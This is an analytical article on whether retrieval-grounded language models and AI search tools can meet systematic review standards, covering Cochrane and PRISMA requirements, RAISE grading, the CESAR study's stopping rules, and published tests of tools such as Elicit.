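# Can retrieval-grounded language models meet the standards of systematic evidence review?

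## What a systematic review requires and how retrieval-grounded models work

A systematic review is a piece of research that answers a question by seeking all the eligible studies on it, using methods fixed in advance and reported in full. Clinical guidelines and drug licensing decisions lean on such reviews, and social policy and environmental science have taken up the form as well. The work is slow. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook, put the time from published protocol to finished review at often more than two years. (Cochrane is an international non-profit network, founded in 1993, that produces reviews of health and social care.)

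A retrieval-grounded language model writes its answer from documents fetched or supplied for the task, usually with citations. If asked whether mindfulness helps adults to stop smoking, it will return several orderly pages with references within minutes. Good prose and genuine references do not establish whether such systems can meet the standards of systematic review.

That mindfulness question comes from Thomas's University College London slides, *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools*. Thomas found that a generated report can look like research while relying on an incomplete search, containing no critical appraisal, and summarising primary papers alongside systematic reviews. Mixing the two risks counting a trial twice, once on its own and once as part of a review. The slides are undated and the tools they describe have since changed, but these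 are still the right faults to look for.

An incomplete search is the hardest of these problems to spot. In *Starting a review*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) identify bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching. If an answer describes eight trials correctly but omits twelve others, most of which found no benefit, it is misleading, yet a reader who checks every reference will find nothing wrong.

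### The steps of a review and the errors they guard against

Cochrane numbers its standards for conducting a review from C1 to C75 and marks each one mandatory or highly desirable. It may refuse to publish a review whose authors skip a mandatory standard without justification.

A systematic review begins with a protocol, a plan that the team writes before it looks at results. For a question about a treatment, the protocol defines the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO), the study designs that count, and the methods of search and analysis. Reviewers who already know the literature can unintentionally fit the eligibility criteria to the findings they expect. Cochrane (2023) lets authors change criteria later if they justify the change, but never because of what the studies found. It also asks them to name the critical outcomes in advance, normally including at least one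 possible benefit and one possible harm, because a team that chooses outcomes afterwards can choose the ones with good results.

The team then searches for studies. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* sets a minimum of three databases: CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of controlled trials), MEDLINE, and Embase if the team has access to it. The team also searches trial registers and the reference lists of included studies. A typical search has three groups of terms, for the condition, the treatment and the study design, with OR between the terms in a group and AND between the groups. Reviewers should avoid NOT where possible, because it may remove relevant records unnoticed. Searching this broadly guards against publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results reach journals more readily than studies without them. Trial registers help because they list trials whether or not they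 were published. The team must document the search well enough for somebody else to repeat it, and rerun it if it will be more than a year old at publication.

A search this broad returns many irrelevant records, so the team screens them, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)* requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study is eligible. The second person catches mistakes and offsets the first one's preferences. For the initial screening of titles and abstracts, however, Cochrane considers a second person only desirable. *Selection of studies*, from JBI, an evidence organisation at the University of Adelaide, is stricter, specifying two or more reviewers at both stages. Anyone who proposes a model as "the second screener" should therefore say which stage and whose rule they mean. A second screener still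 matters at the abstract stage, since *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimated 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study.

EQUATOR Network's *Selection Process*, guidance from a body that promotes good reporting of health research, explains "independently" as meaning that each reviewer is unaware of the other's decisions. A person who sees a model's decision before making their own is not reviewing independently in this sense.

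The full-text check catches studies whose abstracts mislead. A trial that measured the right outcome must stay in the review even if its result was reported in a form that can't be used in a calculation, because dropping such trials carries the trialists' selective reporting into the review's conclusions. When several papers describe a single trial, the team has to group them and count the trial once.

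During data extraction, the team copies study characteristics and results into a structured form it has already tested. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, because errors in these data directly affect the pooled result. For characteristics such as setting or participants' age, it considers a second independent extractor highly desirable but not mandatory. Reviewers also look for retractions and published corrections, and check the size and direction of each effect against the original paper. Direction is easy to get wrong because a high score means improvement on some scales and deterioration on others.

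Reviewers next assess risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct has distorted its result, because even a correctly copied number can come from a bad trial. For randomised trials, Cochrane prefers RoB 2, a tool that divides the assessment into a series of domains. Bias may come from how participants were assigned to groups, from their knowing which treatment they received, or from how investigators collected and reported data. Reviewers judge each result separately, because a trial may record deaths reliably but not pain. Two people make each judgement independently, and they must give their reasons and the source of their information, such as a quotation from the trial report.

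Synthesis combines the results. Where studies are similar enough in participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, the team can run a meta-analysis. The simplest common version is a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of study i)²

Pooling gives more weight to precise studies, which are usually the large ones. Omitting a study can change the result considerably. For example, if one trial of a painkiller shows a fall of 4 points on a pain scale and an equally precise trial shows no change, the pooled effect is a fall of 2 points. Without the second trial, it would be 4. When studies differ too much to average, reviewers describe and compare them in a structured narrative. In both cases, Cochrane wants reviewers to examine how far results vary between studies and consider what may have gone unpublished. It also wants them to read each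 estimate with its confidence interval, because reviewers often mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that a treatment does nothing.

The team then rates the certainty of the whole body of evidence for each outcome. The usual system, GRADE, has four levels, from high to very low, and five reasons to lower a rating: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, indirectness (the studies did not quite address the question asked) and publication bias. Without this step, a reader could mistake a precise average of weak trials for a firm finding.

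Reviewers report their work using PRISMA, a 27-item checklist in seven sections that Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) set out in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. Required details include the full search strategy for every database, the number of people who screened each record, the reasons for excluding studies that looked eligible, and the certainty ratings. A flow diagram tracks the numbers from records found to studies included. Cochrane replaced its own reporting standards with PRISMA in 2023. The checklist makes errors visible but doesn't prevent them. A review with a poor search can still meet it by reporting that search thoroughly, and Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge how well a team conducted its review.

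Under PRISMA, authors should already give details of any automation tools they used for selection, data collection and risk-of-bias assessment. More specific rules for AI are still unsettled. In *PRISMA-trAIce* (August 2026), Moher, Page and colleagues, writing as members of the PRISMA Executive, declined to endorse an AI checklist that other researchers had published under the PRISMA name. They announced that official guidance was on its way.

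### From question to cited text

Most retrieval-grounded systems start by building an index, before anyone asks a question. Software splits documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores each one as text and as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects have vectors that are close together.

The language model first rewrites the user's question as one or more searches. A keyword search looks for matching words. A vector search compares the question's vector with the stored ones, so it can find a trial of "meditation training for tobacco dependence" even if the user typed "mindfulness" and "smoking". Thomas considers this an advantage over the AND/OR search, which can miss studies when the searcher doesn't know every relevant term. The advantage depends on the index containing the right documents and on the model turning the question into good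 searches.

Next the system ranks the passages by estimated relevance and keeps those at the top. This is probably the biggest departure from systematic review, in which a screener decides whether each record meets the criteria. The system instead discards every passage below a cut-off, even if it comes from an eligible study. If 100 studies are eligible and the system keeps 20 passages, it can draw on at most 20 studies, however good the ranking.

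The cut-off exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and because long inputs are slower and more expensive to process. Some models now have context windows of a million tokens (words or word fragments) or more. But at roughly 350 tokens per abstract, the abstracts from 10,000 search results total 3.5 million tokens, not counting the full papers.

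Deep research agents ease the limit by searching in many rounds. In what Thomas describes as agentic search, the agent runs text and vector searches, screens the results, follows up related records and often repeats the process before it returns anything. More rounds should find more studies, but the agent also decides when to stop, usually without a rule fixed beforehand, and a second run may take a different route. Thomas therefore wants evaluators to check whether the same question brings the same results each time, and whether a small change of wording alters them much. He also wants them to check for contamination. If a published review of the question was in the model's training data, the model may be recalling the answer, and the test will overstate its performance.

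After retrieval, the model processes the selected passages together with the question and generates its answer one token at a time. It can also draw on general knowledge from its training, and nothing in the basic mechanism forces a given sentence to come from the retrieved text.

Systems commonly attach citations in one of two ways. Some number the passages and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence. Others let the model write first and then search for a passage that resembles what it wrote. With either method, the cited document may not support the sentence, even when it is real and on the subject. Splitting papers into passages adds another risk, because the model may receive a result without the caveat that appeared two paragraphs later. If the index holds only abstracts, the model has little information for judging risk of bias, because most of what an assessor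 needs is in the methods section.

### One task or the whole question

Language models enter evidence reviews in two quite different ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

In the narrower use, a model performs one defined task on a fixed set of records. For example, a team might run its own search, download 10,000 records and have the model mark each one "include" or "exclude" against the protocol's criteria. Or it might supply 40 included trials and ask how many people each trial randomised to each group. The model gives an answer for every item. The context window hardly matters, because the model can read the abstracts one by one. The team can also score the output against a reference standard, a set of decisions treated as correct, usually those that human reviewers agreed on.

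Flemyng and colleagues wrote jointly for Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence about using AI in reviews. They list eligibility, risk of bias, data extraction, synthesis, certainty ratings and the drafting of conclusions as separate steps where an AI tool may make or suggest a judgement. Review authors may use such a tool if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour. They must keep human oversight and report the tool's name, version and date of use.

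In the wider use, someone types the review question into a tool and takes the answer it returns. Elicit and Consensus search large collections of academic papers. Google's NotebookLM works mainly from documents the user supplies, so its coverage is limited by the user's own search. Deep research agents search the open web. In this use, the system sets the eligibility criteria, the cut-off, the choice of outcomes and the emphasis, mostly without stating them. Many of the answers don't list what the system rejected, so nobody could draw a PRISMA flow diagram from them.

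Losses also compound from one step to the next. If a search finds 90% of the eligible studies and screening keeps 95% of those, the review ends up with 85.5% of the eligible studies (0.90 × 0.95). A screening test on a fixed set of records doesn't measure the search, so a 95% score on it is not evidence that the same model would find 95% of the eligible studies if it also had to search for them.

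Elicit can screen and extract data from a chosen set of papers, and it can also answer questions directly, so "Elicit was accurate" means little unless one knows the task and the version. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, describe a Cochrane project, CESAR, that borrows the adaptive platform design from drug trials. In that design, researchers test several treatments at once against a shared control group, and they can add or drop treatments without restarting the study. The design seems well suited to tools that may be replaced by newer versions before a conventional evaluation is published.

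### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three measures recur in tests of screening. Each compares the model's decisions with the reference standard:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible records that the model includes: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it excludes: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
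- Precision is the share of the records it includes that are in fact eligible: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

In a simplified example, a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible, and each eligible record reports a different study. A model screens all 10,000 records with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
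| Model includes | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Model excludes | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model finds 95 studies and misses 5. It also includes 990 irrelevant records, so its precision is 95 / 1,085, or about 9%. Precision this low may still be acceptable, because the team now has 1,085 records to check instead of 10,000, and the full-text stage will remove the false positives. But nobody will look again at the 5 missed studies unless the team rechecks the exclusions. This asymmetry is why Cochrane tells searchers to maximise sensitivity and asks only for "reasonable" precision.

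Precision also depends heavily on how rare eligible studies are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records were eligible, the same model's precision would rise to 51% (950 of 1,850). Comparing precision across reviews can therefore be misleading.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. The model in the table gets 9,005 of 10,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 90%. A rule that excluded every record would get 9,900 right, an accuracy of 99%, but its sensitivity would be zero. This alone is reason to give closer scrutiny to any study that reports high accuracy on a set with few eligible records.

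Even sensitivity should be interpreted with some care. With 100 eligible studies, an observed sensitivity of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%. With 20 eligible studies, each missed study lowers sensitivity by five percentage points, and a perfect score may be partly luck. Sensitivity also weights all studies equally, even though missing a single large enough trial could reverse the pooled effect, while missing five pilot studies might not change it.

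## Published thresholds for AI tools in evidence reviews

Whether a sensitivity of 95% is good enough depends on how many missed studies are acceptable in a review. Flemyng and colleagues set no minimum score for any task in their joint position statement, which four journals published in late 2025. They leave the decision to the review team, which has to show that a tool works in general and suits the specific review.

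A team can cite published evaluations to show that a tool works in general. Flemyng and colleagues ask teams to consider evaluations by independent methodologists as well as the developer's own. Whether the tool suits a given review depends on how closely the test material resembles the team's. Tests on only open-access papers in English show little about how a tool handles trial reports in Chinese. A team that is still unsure may need to pilot the tool on its own records, though Flemyng and colleagues accept that piloting may not be worth the effort.

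The team should decide this while writing the protocol, considering who will use the review and how much an error would matter. It should also declare any financial or other interest in the tool and, where practical, publish the prompts and outputs.

When a standard gives no numbers, two careful teams can read the same evaluation and reach opposite decisions. More detailed guidance has since left somewhat less room for such disagreement.

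### The five grades of RAISE

The guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers whose aims all four organisations support. It began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, according to Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, and a first version followed in September 2024. The third paper, RAISE 3, deals with choosing and using tools. Its 2026 edition grades the use of AI by review task and type of tool. Cochrane reproduces the five grades:

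- **Acceptable for use:** reviewers may use the output directly if they acknowledge and allow for its limitations.
- **Human verification required:** a person checks the output before use, which typically means reading all of it and correcting it where necessary.
- **Requires validation within the review:** reviewers may use the output if they have tested the tool inside that review and found it adequate, for example comparable to human performance.
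- **Exploratory and supplementary use:** reviewers may rework the output extensively, or use it as an addition to the established process but not as a replacement.
- **Not acceptable for use:** the output has such serious limitations that nobody should rely on it.

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 data items. A team that verifies the output checks all 1,000, whereas a team that validates the tool might check 200 and, if the results are good enough, accept the other 800 unread. Validation therefore saves more work, but it requires a definite threshold for "good enough".

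The table below gives the grades for the main tasks. Some come from the part of RAISE 3 that Cochrane reproduced, others from Thomas and Hair, and the rest from Nested Knowledge's guide, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Nested Knowledge sells review software, so it has a commercial interest in how reviewers read the rules, and it warns that the guide is only its own interpretation of RAISE. The guide's grades match those of Thomas and Hair on screening, data extraction and appraisal of study quality.

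| Task | Grade | Source for the grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulating the question and drafting the protocol with a language model | Human verification required | Cochrane |
| Exploring the literature early on with a search agent | Acceptable for use | Cochrane |
| Drafting the formal search strategy with AI | Exploratory and supplementary use | Nested Knowledge |
| Translating a search query with a language model | Human verification required | Thomas and Hair |
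| Screening | Requires validation within the review | Thomas and Hair |
| Data extraction | Requires validation within the review | Thomas and Hair |
| Quality assessment, including risk of bias | Requires validation within the review | Thomas and Hair |
| Interpreting or summarising results across studies with a language model | Exploratory and supplementary use | Nested Knowledge |
| Quantitative synthesis across studies with a language model | Not acceptable for use | Nested Knowledge |

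RAISE 3 grades search agents such as Elicit and Undermind as acceptable only for getting a sense of the literature at an early stage. It rules them out for any formal evidence retrieval. A vendor could truthfully advertise its agent as "acceptable for use" under RAISE, even though a reviewer who ran the main search with it would be breaking the guidance.

The objection to using language models for synthesis is that combining studies involves more than condensing their text. It requires deciding whether the studies can validly be combined, then testing whether the result holds under different assumptions. As Nested Knowledge reads RAISE, a language model does neither when it summarises. That seems right for a model that only summarises, but less clearly so for an agent that runs a meta-analysis in code and repeats it without the weakest trials. The table in RAISE 3 describes the tools of February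 2026.

Flemyng (2026) writes in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* that the current advice for every tool based on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations". In practice, the team either verifies the output or validates the tool through a study within a review, which tests a method inside a real review. Flemyng also lists reasons to reject a tool before that stage, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims based solely on the developer's own studies, and terms of use that let the provider train models on uploaded papers with no way to opt out.

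### CESAR's design

RAISE gives no numerical threshold for "adequate". Cochrane needed one for CESAR, its platform study, because the investigators have to know when to drop a tool. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. In the control arm, two trained researchers complete each step independently. The investigators compare this with semi-automated and fully automated versions of the same task.

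*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by Gartlehner from April 2026, describes an evaluation of tools in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The updates are a convenience sample, so they may not represent Cochrane's reviews as a whole, but the investigators allocate the tools by block randomisation. They time each task from its start to a verified output. To measure stability, they run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day and check how much recall varies.

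CESAR also tests whether errors change a meta-analysis or a certainty rating. In *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner argues that many people consider AI acceptable as long as it doesn't change a review's findings, but that nobody has yet quantified the risk that it will. This test may be the most useful part of CESAR, because a sensitivity score doesn't measure how much a missed study mattered.

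Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane kept 18 after an initial screen for coverage, maturity and cost, and passed the nine with the highest scores to its scientific advisers. The advisers removed two for lack of public evaluations and ranked the remaining seven. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the other five are in reserve. Cochrane based its selection on information from the developers, without using the tools in practice, and says that selection is not an endorsement.

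It also excluded tools that carry out several tasks autonomously without human oversight. CESAR will therefore provide little evidence about deep research agents.

The study also has an institutional conflict of interest. Its principal investigator, Gartlehner, works at Cochrane Austria and at RTI International, which made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this and reports no personal relationship with either company. Stopping rules fixed in advance make it harder to keep a favoured tool in the study, but somebody still has to judge which extraction errors count as major.

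### The stopping rules

Flemyng gives two limits for each measure. The first, the "futility boundary", is a minimum for the observed score. The second, which CESAR calls a "non-inferiority margin", is the target performance, which the investigators compare with the more optimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. They stop using a tool if it misses either limit.

| Task | Measure | Stop if the observed score is | Stop if even the most optimistic estimate is |
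| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | Sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening only | Specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Data extraction | Sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Data extraction | Major errors | above 3% | above 2% |
| Usability | System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | below 57 | below 75 |

A major error is one that substantially compromises the data and could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. Reversing the direction of a trial's effect would presumably qualify. Moderate errors don't count towards the limit, however many there are.

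The most optimistic estimate is the upper end of the interval for sensitivity, but the lower end for errors, because fewer errors are better. Flemyng's table uses the column heading "upper limit" for every measure. If that heading were applied literally to errors, a tool that made no major errors in 100 items would have to stop, because its upper limit would be about 3.7%. Flemyng and colleagues almost certainly mean the lower limit for errors.

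The extraction limits also differ between sources. The sensitivity limits are 90% and 98% in Gartlehner's April slides, but 92% and 97% in Flemyng's June article. The second error limit is 2.5% in the slides and 2% in the article. These differences are small but could determine whether a tool passes. For example, a tool that found 91% of data items would meet the slides' 90% minimum but not the article's 92% minimum.

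The screening decision depends heavily on the width of the confidence interval, calculated here with the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions. Suppose a tool finds 45 of 50 eligible studies. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, and the interval's upper limit is about 96%. Because a true sensitivity of 95% is still plausible, the tool continues. A second tool finds 180 of 200, which is also 90%, but the larger sample narrows the interval and lowers the upper limit to about 93%, so this tool stops. At an observed sensitivity of 90%, the decision changes from continuing to stopping at roughly 73 eligible studies.

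A tool can thus stay in the study because there is too little evidence to remove it. If it finds 8 of 8 eligible studies, its score is perfect, but the lower limit of the interval is only 68%. It would have to find 73 of 73 to raise that limit to 95%. Updates that each add only a few new studies can't provide that many unless the investigators pool them. Studies from the same review tend to be alike, however, so the simple formula makes the pooled interval too narrow.

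The name "non-inferiority margin" could mislead readers who know it from drug trials, where a new treatment normally has to clear the margin at the unfavourable end of its interval. CESAR's rule uses the favourable end. This is a sensible way to discard weak tools early, but a tool that passes has not demonstrated 95% sensitivity.

The 80% minimum adds little, because with more than a handful of eligible studies, any tool that scores below 80% also has an interval whose upper end is below 95%, so its use would stop anyway. For major errors, the fixed limit matters more than the interval. A tool with a major error rate of 2.5% would pass the 3% limit, and the lower end of its interval would rise above 2% only after about 3,000 data items.

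The rules favour the tools in two further ways. At the title and abstract stage they set no limit on specificity, so a tool that included every record would pass with 100% sensitivity while saving no work. The investigators measure time, and Flemyng counts inefficiency as a reason to stop using a tool, but the stopping rules include no time limit. The rules also treat each task separately, so losses can compound. Sensitivity of 95% at both screening stages leaves about 90% of the eligible studies, and 80% at both leaves 64%.

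Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. The University for Continuing Education Krems lists the project's end date as 30 November 2026. The article Gartlehner and colleagues published in August is the protocol and contains no scores for either tool.

### Where the numbers came from

The sensitivity limits are based largely on opinion. In June 2025 Cochrane opened a survey to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reported the survey that July. According to Gartlehner's slides, the minimum is the 25th percentile of what respondents expected and the target is the 75th, so about three quarters of respondents expected more than the minimum that CESAR adopted. The investigators also took expert advice from the AI methods group that the four review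 organisations share. The limits on major errors have a firmer basis, since the slides link them to an earlier study of AI-assisted data extraction in real reviews.

Standards based on a survey may be unreliable because people who choose to answer questions about AI may not be typical of those who write or use reviews. More importantly, a survey measures what people are willing to accept, and someone who asks for 95% sensitivity may not know how often missing the other 5% of studies changes a review's conclusion. Fixed limits also don't account for how well people do the same work. A single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, and so would miss CESAR's target by a wide margin.

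The investigators had little other evidence to use, though, since CESAR is itself meant to produce evidence on how errors affect conclusions. Any fixed threshold is also better than one a team picks after seeing the scores, and Flemyng advises authors who set their own thresholds to do so in advance. Flemyng (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreement on what level of performance is "good enough" or how confident reviewers should be that a tool reaches it, and Thomas and Hair describe the same lack of consensus. The thresholds are therefore reasonable grounds for dropping a tool from a study, but weak grounds for telling authors everywhere that a tool is safe.

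A single threshold per task may be the wrong form. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, propose three tiers for data extraction, with the amount of automation depending on the type of data, the complexity of the task and the risk. To see why tiers could help, suppose a review needs 1,000 data items, including 200 outcome results. A tool that misses 30 items meets the 97% target exactly, but if all 30 are outcome results, the team has lost 15% of the numbers its meta-analysis depends on.

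## Finding the studies

CESAR starts at screening, so none of its limits apply to the search. The search still restricts every later stage, because screeners can't include a study it missed. Reviewers may find a few missing studies in reference lists, but *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026), which pairs published reviews with their original queries, describes losses at this stage as hardly recoverable.

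Researchers have tested AI tools less for searching than for screening. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (2026) collected 222 evaluations of AI tools up to early 2025, of which 137 covered title and abstract screening and 42 covered searching.

### Boolean search and semantic ranking

A Boolean search, the AND/OR kind that review teams run, returns every match, whether there are 300 or 30,000. The query (vaping OR e-cigarette) AND (adolescent OR teenager) would miss a record that refers to adolescents only as "young people". But anyone who reads the query can work out why, and the team can fix this by adding a term.

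A semantic search, which ranks records by vector similarity, would probably find the "young people" paper without help. But no particular score separates eligible studies from the rest, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. If an eligible study falls below it, the user has no query that would explain why.

Librarians run Boolean searches in several databases because no database covers every journal. In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Embase and MEDLINE together reached 95% recall in 48% of reviews. Embase, MEDLINE, Web of Science and Google Scholar together retrieved every included reference in 72% of reviews. These figures are slightly too high because the calculation leaves out included studies that no database search retrieved.

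### How searches lose studies

A search can miss a study that is in the index, so librarians distinguish coverage (what the index contains) from recall (what the search finds). Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016) measured both in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*. They measured recall by looking through the first 1,000 Google Scholar results of each search for the studies that the finished review had included. They then measured coverage by searching for those studies one by one.

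Paywalls are a problem for tools that need the full text. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 scoping review, used Elicit alongside conventional searches. In July 2026 Elicit ranked 5,000 records for one part of the review and selected 20 for full-text screening, but it had no full text for 10. A human reviewer judged six of those 10 potentially relevant and retrieved them. None fully met the criteria, so the missing texts caused no harm in this case.

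Coverage can also be uneven across publishers and publication dates. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a 102-article database on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. It advises researchers to search with subscription access, see where the tool was blocked, and check whether older articles or some publishers' journals are missing.

A trial's language can also affect whether a search finds it. In the 2005 study *A simplified search strategy for identifying randomised controlled trials*, a brief search missed 29 trials that belonged in 12 reviews. Twelve of the 29 were not in English, and 11 were in Embase but not MEDLINE.

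Some trials are never published in a journal. In *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews*, Alqaidoom, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) searched trial registers for 101 reviews that had not included such a search. They found more eligible trials for 63 of the reviews, but results that could be used in a meta-analysis for only 20. Adding those results did not change the pooled estimates on average. This is some evidence that missed studies often matter less than feared, although estimates in individual reviews may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The comparison also excludes trials that posted no results, which are the most likely to have had disappointing findings.

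### Independent tests of AI search tools

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) is the most informative independent test. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder entered the questions from four recent evidence reviews into Elicit Pro's dedicated review mode. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant from the more than 126 million indexed by Semantic Scholar, then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review. They report that the underlying language model was GPT-3, which was already several generations old.

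For papers that only Elicit found, they asked the original reviewers whether each one met the criteria.

| Review | Eligible, found by both | Original review only | Elicit only | Elicit's sensitivity | Elicit's precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms of vaping in young people | 14 | 42 | 2 | 27.6% | 42.1% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 12 | 38 | 1 | 25.5% | 43.3% |
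| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 32 | 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 12 | 29 | 4 | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. It missed 125 of the 195 papers the reviews had included. Of the missed papers, 34 were among its 500 results but failed its screening. The other 91 were not in those results, so even perfect screening would have recovered only 104 of the 195 papers, or 53%.

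The main cause of those 91 losses was the ranking combined with the 500-paper limit. Semantic Scholar included 76 of the papers, so poor coverage explains few of the losses. Of those 76, 51 were open access, so paywalls don't explain most of the losses either.

Elicit's average precision was 41.8% after its screening, while the original searches' was 7.55% before the human reviewers screened the results, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Before screening, at least 115 of Elicit's 2,000 results (about 6%) were eligible, which is close to the original searches' precision.

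The 94.5% for the original reviews is probably too high as well, because it doesn't count studies that both methods missed. As a rough check, the reviews had already found 70 of the 81 eligible studies that Elicit found, or 86%. All these figures are based on four reviews, two of them by one of the investigators, and on one question typed into Elicit for each review, though an experienced user would probably try several.

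Broader evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises a living review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, last updated with an October 2025 search. The review's 18 studies of search automation covered 22 tools. Median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%, but recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so median recall is a poor guide to how any particular tool performs.

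*TaxoBench* (2026) tested how well seven deep research agents could find the papers that experts had cited. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Three newer agents, tested later, found at most 25%, and they raised recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered precision.

These scores are low partly because *TaxoBench* counts papers that experts chose to cite, not studies that met eligibility criteria. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that such lists are a poor reference standard, because authors often cite papers for reasons other than their topic. It also describes a deep research pipeline that reads a whole paper and repeatedly follows its references. The pipeline found about ten times as many of the cited papers as a plain keyword search did, but that is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show how the pipeline would compare with a librarian.

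*The Elephant in the Room* (Nekolaichuk, 2026) describes a larger test of Undermind against 50 systematic reviews in exercise science, but the conference abstract gives only the design. *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (Tay) describes Elicit, Undermind and SciSpace moving from fixed workflows towards agents, so Lau and Golder's scores may no longer apply to the current Elicit.

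### Elicit's own figures

The results from Elicit, the vendor, are far better. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a test on 888 Cochrane reviews, at a conference in November 2026. They used each review's title as a semantic search query and found, on average, 95.0% of the studies it included. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer.

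Part of the gap between 39.5% and 95.0% may be real improvement. Elicit now advertises gathering up to 40,000 papers per review, compared with the 500 Lau and Golder had. But a longer list raises recall even if the ranking is no better, and Tang and colleagues' abstract gives neither the length of the lists nor the precision of the search. Without at least one of those figures, a reader can't tell how much screening 95.0% recall would require.

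The test also counted only studies with a working DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. This excluded many register entries and unpublished reports and some older papers, which are the studies a search is most likely to miss. The average review contributed only eight or nine studies, which made a perfect score easier to reach. An independent team could learn a good deal by asking the current version Lau and Golder's four questions and publishing the length of each list.

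### Boolean queries written by models

A model can also write the Boolean query for a database to run. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested this on 81 published reviews, using a series of prompts to turn each review's PICO elements into a query. Mean recall was 62% with the PICO elements supplied in the test dataset and 87% with elements the researchers extracted using their own prompt, so a better statement of the question was enough to produce a large gain.

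The averages don't show how often a query retrieved all of the included studies or none of them. In the first version, 35 queries retrieved all of them and 18 retrieved none. In the second, 62 retrieved all of them and 3 retrieved none. A Boolean query can easily miss every study, because one badly chosen group of terms joined with AND can remove every eligible record. Reviewers can guard against this by checking that the query retrieves a few studies they already know to be eligible. The test was also fairly easy, because every target study was in PubMed.

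*ReviewPilot* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, reduces the risk by requiring only the concepts that determine eligibility. For example, if a review will compare results by age but accepts all ages, the query shouldn't require age. Researchers can edit the query before the system runs it, and the system saves the query with its settings, result counts and any errors. But users can also limit the number of records taken from each source, and a low limit would bring back the cut-off problem.

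Models may save less time than they seem to. Translating a query between databases is slow, but in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, Wills (2026), who builds searches for review teams, expects that checking a model's translation would take about as long as translating the query by hand. Each database has its own subject headings, and a model may invent or overlook one.

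### Errors in human searches

Human searches are a flawed benchmark. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined 137 published PubMed strategies and found errors in 92.7%. Some errors were harmless, such as listing a term twice, but 78.1% of the strategies had an error that could reduce recall, most often a missing synonym (54.0%) or word variant (49.6%). An earlier study of Cochrane reviews, which used a somewhat different list of errors, found at least one error in 90.5% of strategies. These percentages don't show how many eligible studies the searches missed because of the errors, and searching a second database may recover some of those studies.

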